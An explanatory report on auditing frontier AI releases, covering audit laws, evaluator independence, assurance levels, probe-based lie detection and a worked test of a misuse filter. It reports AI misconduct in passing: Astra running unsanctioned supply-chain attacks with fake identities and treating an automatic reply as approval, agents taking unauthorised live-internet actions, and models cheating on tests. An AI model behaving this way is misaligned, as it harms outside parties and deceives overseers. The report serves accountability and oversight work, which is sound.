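Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. This brings in firms with long experience of financial auditing, but they may have nobody who can test a hacking agent.

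The audit report must describe the deficiencies the auditor found and, where appropriate, how to fix them. It must also state the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the auditor's access, so a reader could tell whether the auditor found no problem with the filter or never got to test it. But AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the company, and it doesn't require anyone to publish it.

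Registration is weak evidence of an auditor's quality. Auditors describe their services and procedures, and the state publishes the information with a notice that it does not endorse them. The agency estimated that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

SB 813, the other law, creates a voluntary credential for auditors beyond registration. According to Mondaq, applicants must show the agency that they have expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing suitable measures and methods. The state designates successful applicants as independent verification organisations, which must report every year on their methods, governance and any funding that bears on their independence.

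Companies have a modest legal reason to hire such an auditor. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's having had the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts have not yet decided how much weight to give it.

BSA, a software industry group, objected that a state credential could favour particular methods too early and lead people to expect that companies need a designated verifier, even where other forms of accountability would work better. The first concern is reasonable because methods for testing AI change quickly. But while the state waits, every company can decide for itself what counts as a competent audit.

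Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom sped up their implementation. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) set the deadline for opening the registry 13 months earlier than AB 1405 did, but did not change when the ban on unregistered audits begins.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | Recommendations to the Governor on stronger Californian laws |
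| May 1, 2027 | California's criteria for independent verification organisations |
| December 1, 2027 | California's registry of auditors |
| January 1, 2028 | Start of Illinois's duty to have annual audits |
| January 1, 2029 | Start of California's ban on unregistered audits |

The recommendations had to cover whether California should require every large developer to have a designated verifier on site. They also had to cover independent checks of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already produce. If California adopted both ideas, a verifier would see much of the evidence behind a deployment plan, but would have no stages to check unless the state also required developers to write them down.

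### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the only commitment is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to control and monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board should receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

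National Law Review points out that the Accord does not define an independent auditor or specify what one should test. The Accord also does not require companies to publish the results, and it has no penalties. A company could therefore keep its commitment by hiring a friendly firm to examine a narrow question in private. For a deployment plan, the board committee is the Accord's most useful feature, because an auditor can report to it over the heads of the executives who want to launch. But the Accord does not specify what the committee should do about a serious finding.

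### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the Accord by pledging to admit embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

By mid-October, the pledges had led to an argument over contracts, and only one evaluator had been named. Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, but was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Reuters did not name an embedded evaluator at OpenAI.

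Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. One person said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by October 8.

Anthropic said the account did not describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models worked. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator may need its approval to publish, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is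 to remove confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable. An evaluator who knows how a filter works could help an attacker get past it, and one who knows how a company trains its models could be very valuable to a competitor. But the same facts often matter for safety. If testers found that the example developer's filter failed on requests in a certain programming language, the developer could fairly keep the name of the language confidential, but it should not be able to hide the failure on the same grounds.

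The Financial Express opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes a way to separate the two. The company could correct errors and point out dangerous details, but an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions, and any serious disagreement. This would work better than a company veto, but somebody would have to appoint the reviewer and pay for one who could act before the next stage began.

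Some of the proposed protections for secrets would also make evaluators less effective. One proposal is to have company employees observe embedded teams as they work, but staff might then be less willing to tell an evaluator about a problem. Another is to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on one client and less able to compare companies.

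More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have, at a minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The letter cannot bind companies, and as long as evaluators need a company's permission for access, the company can choose evaluators who ask for less.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two reviewers can both report that a plan is sound while meaning very different things. One may have read the company's documents for a week and the other may have spent months inside its systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much confidence an audit supports. The last column of this table applies them to the example release:

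| Level | What the auditor can see | Confidence it supports | What it could establish for the example release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Limited conclusions, mainly about that system | The agent and filter perform as reported in the tests the auditor ran |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Broader conclusions about risks across the company | Logs, exemptions and approvals also match the plan |
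| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions left unchecked | High confidence in the company's practices | The plan also holds for internal use and other ways to reach the agent |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect a company that is trying to mislead the auditor | No materially significant deception by the company | The auditor tested the real agent and saw the real records |

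AAL-1 is the highest level that AI audits currently reach, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters a great deal for a deployment audit. An AAL-1 auditor could confirm that the filter catches 98% of harmful test requests without learning that the 40 organisations in stage 1 are exempt from it. To find that out, the auditor would need customer settings and probably interviews with staff. An AAL-2 audit could also have caught a gap like the one at Anthropic, whose filters did not cover contractors' chats for about a year.

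An auditor can have deeper access without receiving copies of everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to part of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that the company can't share directly. Gomez and colleagues add time limits on access and the option of a clean room, a closed environment for examining sensitive information. An AI summary is a weak substitute when the auditor is checking whether the company is hiding something, because the auditor would have to trust whoever chose the system and its inputs.

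AAL-4 would establish that the company had not seriously misled the auditor, but even that would not prove the release is safe, because the company itself could have overlooked a danger.

### How access, data and computing power compare

Companies resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, so it is useful to know when an auditor can manage without it. Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits, each with a small neural network called a probe as the auditor. They varied the probe's size (a stand-in for computing power), the number of queries or transcripts it could use, and its level of access to the model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, and the third added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations that produce the answer. They ran each combination 64 times.

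| Task | Models audited | Data | Size of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect a developer reporting the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect lies by a language model | 4 open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

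Seeing inside the model hardly helped auditors estimate the gap between groups. More access reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

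Catching a dishonest developer required access to more than the model's predictions. Goyal and colleagues chose each false response to look plausible, then measured the probability that a probe would rate a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the model's prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The resulting score of about 0.69 is still far from reliable.

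In the lie detection task, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With one layer and 100 transcripts, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98. How much the access helped depended on the model. Using only the text of the reply, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral.

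The lie detectors were trained on lies from models instructed to deceive, and they did much worse on other kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. When a model lied by choosing a wrong answer because the user seemed dangerous, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, probably because the probes fit the old kind too closely.

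Some of these results are more relevant to a deployment audit than others. Testing the example developer's filter resembles the first task, since the auditor can count how many harmful requests get through without seeing the model's internals. The test is much more reliable with more requests. A filter that actually catches only 95% of harmful requests would still score 98% or better about 12% of the time in a test of 100 requests, but almost never in a test of 1,000.

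The manipulation task addresses a danger for any auditor of a plan, that the company might show the auditor something other than what its customers will use. But Goyal and colleagues' classifiers took five numbers as input and made a yes-or-no prediction. A dishonest company could fake far more with an agent that works for hours with many tools, and perhaps could also make mistakes in more places. The experiment supports the general point that an auditor who sees only outputs can miss a false answer, but we can infer little about a frontier agent from the size of the gain from each layer.

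The lie detection task used real language models, so its results should carry over better. But the models lied in a benchmark with known answers, while an auditor of a new agent will not know in advance when it is lying or what kind of lie to expect. The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 is therefore a better guide to a deployment audit than the high scores on familiar lies. The probes were also tiny, so their small gains from extra computing power do not show that an auditor could save money on long tests of an agent's hacking skill, which may need a lot of computing just to run the agent.

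Goyal and colleagues cautiously conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. For the example release, an auditor would get many queries to test the filter and some access to the model's internals to look for signs of deception. To check who is exempt from the filter, the auditor would need records that the experiment did not include.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

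The investigation of the Hugging Face incident by two outside non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, shows what access a company granted after a serious failure. Goyal and colleagues list the restrictive terms. Reuters confirms the six days at OpenAI and the redactions, but the number of researchers, the seven agreed questions and the ban on querying the main model rest on Goyal and colleagues' reading of METR's report.

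According to Reuters, the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

The ban on queries limited what the investigators could learn from even a complete record. They could use the transcripts to see what the agents did and form explanations of why, but they could not test those explanations by running the same model again with one thing changed. For example, they could not remove the target that seemed to prompt the attack and see whether the model still attacked. Fixing the questions in advance creates a similar problem, because someone may think of the most important question only after reading the logs.

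METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. A company can therefore influence a report without having a veto over it, because evaluators want companies to keep inviting them.

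An auditor of the example release could ask for better terms before stage 1 begins, when the developer still needs a favourable review. The contract could guarantee that the auditor can query the exact version in the plan, see complete logs from the first day, and add questions. It could also require the developer to explain each redaction to its board, so that somebody with authority over the release sees what was withheld from the public.

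## How the review is carried out

Once the contract is signed, the auditor of the example release has about six weeks, the length of stage 1, because the developer needs the findings before paying customers get access in stage 2. The auditor can spend that time reading what the developer has written, running new tests, or both.

Reading takes less work and can cover the whole plan. An early published example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and METR assessed the argument using drafts and other material that Anthropic supplied. But a reviewer who starts from the company's document may overlook whatever the company overlooked. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead made its own assessment of the risks from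 misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

Reviews of risk reports are not yet routine. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not.

### Scope and standard

Before opening any files, the auditor writes down which claims to check and what result would contradict each one. A narrow scope, such as the filter alone, leaves time for thorough tests, but the auditor might never learn that some customers don't have the filter. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. They want audits to follow a standard process, with auditors free to adjust the scope as problems emerge. For the example release, the auditor could read the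 whole plan, run fresh tests of the filter, the agent's behaviour and the rollback, and keep a week free for unexpected problems.

An auditor can judge a developer against its own plan or against an outside measure of safety. Checking the developer against its own figures gives clear answers, but the developer chose those figures. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, so the auditor should report separately on whether, for example, a filter catches the promised 98% of harmful requests and whether 98% is enough. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues, citing Homewood and colleagues' research, saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about whether companies comply with their safety frameworks. Outside reviewers mostly examined particular capabilities and safeguards.

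The auditor also has to define "harmful" and "caught" before testing the 98% figure. A request might count as harmful if it asks for help that the plan forbids, and as caught only if the filter keeps every usable part of an answer from reaching the customer. If the two sides leave these definitions until the results are in, each will prefer the ones that suit it.

### The version under review

The auditor then confirms that the model in the tests is the one the developer will release. The easiest option is to take the developer's word for it. Computing a hash of the model's weights on the developer's servers gives stronger evidence, but it would miss a different filter or system prompt, which could change the results just as much. A third option is to send the same requests to the test version and to an account with the settings that stage 2 customers will have. This covers the whole system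 and would reveal large differences, though probably not small ones, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. For the example release, the auditor should compute the hash and run the filter tests through a stage 2 account.

A single set of test results may cover several versions of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release version of Astra, a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals, and two versions with safeguards. The scores on biological knowledge came from the pre-release version, while the result for reproducing published biological AI models came from the helpful-only version. An auditor who combined these results would not be describing any version that people can use.

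The target of a test attack also has to match the version people actually use. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. The conclusion held, but if the experts had stopped at the first success, they would have overstated what they had shown.

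### Gaps in the plan and the evidence behind it

The auditor can find gaps by comparing the plan with a list of required entries. This is quick, and any two auditors should get the same answer. In the example, it would reveal that the stage conditions and the entry on fine-tuning are missing. The auditor can also assume that every entry is true and ask how somebody might still use the agent to attack a hospital. This takes more skill, but it can reveal harms that nobody put on the list. The developer deletes its logs after 30 days, so on the first day the auditor should ask it to keep everything until the review ends.

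Next, the auditor traces each safety claim back to the original records. METR did this with the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and development in key fields. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of its tests. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

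Five of them had given a different answer at first. Anthropic followed up with the five and concluded that they had either been forecasting something else or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But its correspondence with METR showed that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One answer out of 16 hardly changes the overall result, but readers of the published report could not have found the mistake.

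Tracing can also show that an argument is missing a step. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields, assuming that a model would automate AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. In the example release, the auditor should ask who wrote the requests behind the 98% and whether the developer used any of them to train the filter. If it did, the score partly measures memorisation.

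### Rerunning the developer's tests

The auditor can rerun every test or only a sample, either alone or by watching the developer's staff run them. A sample leaves time for other work, and the auditor should pick most of it at random so that the developer can't prepare for particular tests. The sample should always include the tests that the safety case relies on most. Watching the developer's staff is faster than building a separate setup, but any mistake in the developer's setup would also affect the rerun.

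On September 22, 2026, 19 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A rerun on someone else's equipment might have caught the error before launch.

It also helps to read what the model did during the test, not just its score. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because some interim versions of Astra had used the name of a variable in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to look for. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, according to its own summary.

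If the auditor of the example release reruns the developer's requests and the filter again catches 98%, the developer reported its result accurately. However, the auditor cannot tell from the rerun whether the developer chose requests that were easy to catch.

### Testing the filter with new requests

To test the filter, the auditor writes 500 new harmful requests. The auditor and the developer can agree in advance on the types of request and how heavily to disguise them, so that the developer can't later dismiss the test as unrealistic. The developer should not see the requests themselves, or it could adjust the filter to catch them.

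The filter catches 470 of the 500, or 94%. To find out how far chance might explain the gap, the auditor calculates a 95% interval. It contains every true catch rate *p* for which the observed 94% lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.94 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500)

Solving this for *p* gives a range of about 91.6% to 95.8%, which does not include 98%. A filter that caught 98% would miss about 10 of 500 requests, but this one missed 30. The probability that a 98% filter would miss 30 or more is less than one in a million.

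The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for the auditor's choice of requests. A different auditor might write easier requests and get 97%. The developer's claim still fails because the safety case requires the filter to work on requests from new customers, and the filter did much worse on requests that were new to it.

A drop from 98% to 94% triples the share of harmful requests that get through, from 2% to 6%. An attacker who rewrites a request then needs 33 independent attempts, instead of 100, for an 87% chance of getting one through.

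Stage 2 therefore waits for a retest, and the auditor has to decide what would count as passing. With another 500 requests, up to 16 misses would leave 98% inside the interval, but the result would also be compatible with a filter that catches only 97%. Showing that the filter catches more than 98% would require no more than three misses. A filter that catches exactly 98% would do this well only about 1% of the time, so the developer would almost always fail even though its claim was true.

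A larger test reduces this problem. With 2,000 requests, the filter could miss up to 27 and the result would still support a true catch rate above 98%. A filter with a true rate of 99% would pass about 95% of the time. The developer would do better to improve the filter until it comfortably exceeds the promised rate, or to promise a lower one. The retest should also include harmless requests, because the easiest way to catch more attacks is to block more of everything.

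### Safeguards off and safeguards on

The filter test measured the product as customers will use it. An auditor can also switch the safeguards off and test the underlying model, which measures something different. AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows why the two results need separate labels.

AISI had a practical reason to be careful. In an earlier evaluation, it gave agents a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. New tests of a capable agent can therefore cause the harm that the review is supposed to prevent. This is one argument for relying more on documents, though reviewers can also respond by simulating the agent's surroundings.

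*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested the model for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that the target depends on. The researchers gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge with a defined target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times and switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

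According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested Astra before its public release. Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a typical severe case, Astra found an open-source project related to the target, wrote malicious code, opened an account under a fake identity and asked the project's maintainer to accept the code. It sometimes sent harmless contributions first to gain trust.

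Souly and colleagues then added a line to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. They tried this on the 10 scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing. The change reduced the number of runs in which the model acted against outsiders from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. In the same scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

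These figures describe the model without its classifiers, which are one of its main protections. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, so 29.2% is probably higher than the rate at which Astra attacks outsiders when customers use it. The figure is still useful to an auditor because it shows how much depends on the classifiers. If they fail, or if the company exempts a trusted customer from them, little besides the model's instructions may prevent an attack.

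An auditor would have to rerun the same scenarios with the classifiers on to learn about the released product. Multiplying 29.2% by the share of attacks the classifiers usually miss would not work, because a model may disguise its most serious attacks best. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Souly and colleagues consider the main potential limitation of their results.

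AISI switched off the safeguards in a later test of hacking ability as well. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. No human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI disclosed both facts, without which a reader might conclude that the models could break into any well-run company.

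The auditor of the example release should test the developer's claim that the agent will not attack anyone on its own, first without the filter and then with it. The 40 organisations in stage 1 may be exempt from the filter, in which case the results without it apply to the agent they are using.

### Staff interviews

Interviews can show whether people work the way the plan describes. The auditor can speak to people the developer proposes or choose names from the staff list. Proposed interviewees usually know the subject, but they may also know what the company wants them to say. The auditor should therefore choose most interviewees from the staff list and include some junior staff, such as an engineer who answers alerts at night. If the engineer doesn't know who can withdraw the agent, the developer will probably struggle to keep its four-hour promise.

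In the Anthropic survey that METR reviewed, Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. An auditor should therefore interview employees without managers present and question those who reported no problems as closely as those who did.

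### Rehearsing the rollback

The easiest rehearsal to run is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through what they would do. It does not disturb customers and quickly shows whether two people each think the other is in charge. But it cannot show whether the servers will stop the agent, or whether copies of it are still finishing tasks inside customers' networks.

In a live rehearsal, the developer actually withdraws the agent. Stage 1 is a good time to do this because only 40 organisations lose the service, and the developer can warn them that it will happen sometime in the six weeks. The staff who respond to alerts should not know the date. The auditor could plant a false report of an attack and time both the decision and the withdrawal, since the plan does not state when the four hours begin. After four hours, the auditor would try to reach the agent in every way that customers can.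 A tabletop exercise beforehand would remove the simple mistakes.

### Forms of conclusion

For each claim, the auditor reaches one of four conclusions:

| Conclusion | When it applies | What a reader may believe | Possible use in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The auditor checked enough evidence, and it bears out the claim | The claim held for this version under the stated conditions | The chief technology officer approved stage 1 in writing |
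| Supported with exceptions | The claim holds apart from cases that the auditor names | The claim held outside those cases | Only vetted organisations have accounts, except for one customer's contractors |
| Not supported | The evidence contradicts the claim or is too weak to establish it | Nobody should rely on the claim as it stands | The filter catches 98% of harmful requests |
| Unable to conclude | The auditor could not get or produce the necessary evidence | Nothing either way | The developer can withdraw the agent in four hours, if it refused a live rehearsal |

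A release may be unsafe even if the auditor supports every claim, because the developer may have left out an important one. A claim judged "not supported" may also still be true. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR therefore rates each major claim separately for how clearly the company presents the evidence, how well the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. It agreed with four of the five claims it rated and was uncertain about the other, but found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of the five.

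METR could agree because it had other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR (2026) relied on similar evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the same model's sabotage risk. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident.

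An auditor who reviews a plan before release doesn't have this kind of evidence. The stage 1 logs can partly replace it, but use by 40 vetted organisations cannot reveal as much as public use. The auditor should therefore expect to write "unable to conclude" more often than METR would. That conclusion is serious when the question is whether anyone can stop an agent that can hack, though a developer may prefer to treat it as a mild version of "supported". The rules or contract behind the audit determine how either bad conclusion affects the release.

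### Writing the finding

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow the same structure, covering the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. The board and executives would get the full text, as would regulators in some cases, and the public could get a shorter version. Within the report, each finding should contain enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. The finding on the filter could read:

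For example, a developer might state in its plan that its misuse filter catches 98% of harmful requests. To test this claim, the auditor sends 500 new harmful requests to the version named in the plan, through an account with stage 2 settings. The developer agrees to the types of request in advance but does not see the requests. The filter catches 470 of them, or 94% (95% interval 91.6% to 95.8%), and misses 30, where a filter that met the claim would miss about 10. On the developer's own requests, it again catches 98%, and the auditor finds no sign that the developer misreported its own test. The auditor concludes that the claim is not supported, and notes that the result applies only to this version and these types of request and that the test did not measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks. It recommends that stage 2 wait until the developer has repaired the filter and it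 has passed a retest with 2,000 new requests.

The auditor should put the 30 missed requests in a confidential annex. The developer needs them to repair the filter, but anyone else could use them to get past it.

### Checking corrections

The developer should see a draft before the report is final, because auditors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. In the example, the developer might object that eight of the 30 missed requests were legitimate security work. If the auditor agreed and dropped them, the filter would have caught 470 of 492, or 95.5%, and the upper end of the interval would still be about 97%. The auditor should then apply the same stricter definition to the 470 requests the filter caught. Otherwise, only missed requests would be removed from the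 count.

METR handled corrections by publishing two versions of its review. The original covers Anthropic's report as METR received it. In the updated version, METR accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make and dropped one significant and one minor issue. METR recommends that readers use the original. Publishing both credits the company for fixing mistakes and still lets the public see what the reviewers found. The arrangement was a pilot, though, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version.

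Fixing only the failures listed in the report is easier than fixing the product. If the developer just blocks the 30 requests the auditor found, the filter will catch those but may be no better at catching others. The auditor should therefore retest with new requests.

### How reviews fail

Giving the auditor too little time is probably the easiest way to spoil a review. METR began its review of the automated research section on March 6, 2026, sent Anthropic a first list of disagreements after 19 days, and published on May 8. It spent those nine weeks mostly on documents, and covered only one section of one report. The auditor of the example release has six weeks to review an entire plan and must also run tests. Some of those tests are slow no matter how many staff the auditor has. In AISI's simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours.

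Short tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Some runs in the supply-chain study ended while the model was still struggling to open a fake account, so Souly and colleagues treat their attack rates as lower bounds. An auditor who runs out of time should list the unchecked claims as "unable to conclude". Starting the document review before stage 1 would leave more of the six weeks for testing.

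Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. It is better to allow urgent repairs during the review, record each one, and repeat the tests it might affect. Freezing the agent instead would leave known flaws in place while customers used it. If the developer retrains the agent in the fifth week, the auditor will have to redo most of the testing.

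Tests chosen by the developer can mislead a reviewer even if the developer reports them honestly. In its system card, OpenAI described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's test with forbidden targets, Sol went after them in more than half of its runs and Astra never did. In scenarios that AISI wrote itself, Astra attacked outsiders several times as often as Sol. Both results may be correct, since the two organisations tested different situations. But a reviewer who had only rerun OpenAI's test would have concluded that the new model was better behaved and missed the situations in which it was worse.

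OpenAI revised the card six days after launch. It clarified how the forbidden-target test related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident, and added that seeing no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. AISI published its results on September 28, more than three weeks after the launch and too late for the first customers to consider.

A standard can be so vague that no result would fail it. In Anthropic's survey, the most reassuring answer to the main question was that the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with "unlikely" defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen that answer while believing the chance was 40%. METR pointed out that the survey therefore could not show the risk was very low, and suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%. The survey's title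 and wording also revealed that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, which METR thought might nudge employees towards ruling that out.

While setting the standard, an auditor can catch untestable claims by asking the developer what result would make it withdraw each one. For the claim that "the filter catches 98% of harmful requests", the developer can answer with a number. If the claim is that the filter is "robust" and nobody can name a result that would disprove it, the auditor should have the developer rewrite it before testing begins.

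## Whether a release should wait for approval

The auditor of the example release recommended that the developer repair the misuse filter before opening stage 2 to paying customers. The developer could open stage 2 anyway, unless a law or contract makes the recommendation binding.

A bad finding might only inform the public, or it might start a consultation between the company and the government. A stronger law would let the government ask a court to halt the release, or let an agency halt it directly. Under an approval regime, the release can't begin until an agency agrees.

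Requiring approval differs most from the alternatives when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Without that requirement, a court or agency needs evidence that something is wrong to halt a release. If the auditor wrote "unable to conclude" because the developer refused a live rehearsal of the rollback, they would have little such evidence, and the release would go ahead. If approval were required, the developer would have to hold the rehearsal first.

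Politicians, companies and campaign groups have proposed American rules of all these kinds. Congress had not passed any of the bills by the start of December 2026.

### Disclosure and consultation

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. Khan describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.)

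Disclosure would put some pressure on the example developer. Banks might not buy an agent after reading that its filter missed three times as many harmful requests as promised. But customers care most about risks to themselves, and may not mind much that the agent could help somebody attack a hospital.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, relies on private consultation. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. Mondaq reports that classified benchmarks of hacking ability will determine which models qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. In his *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called the order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth".

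The government may have more influence over releases than the order suggests. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The blueprint does not list the releases, but the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 show that the government does intervene. If ARI is right, developers already need a kind of approval, without a published standard for getting it. A statute might then give them more certainty.

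### Powers to halt a release

Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

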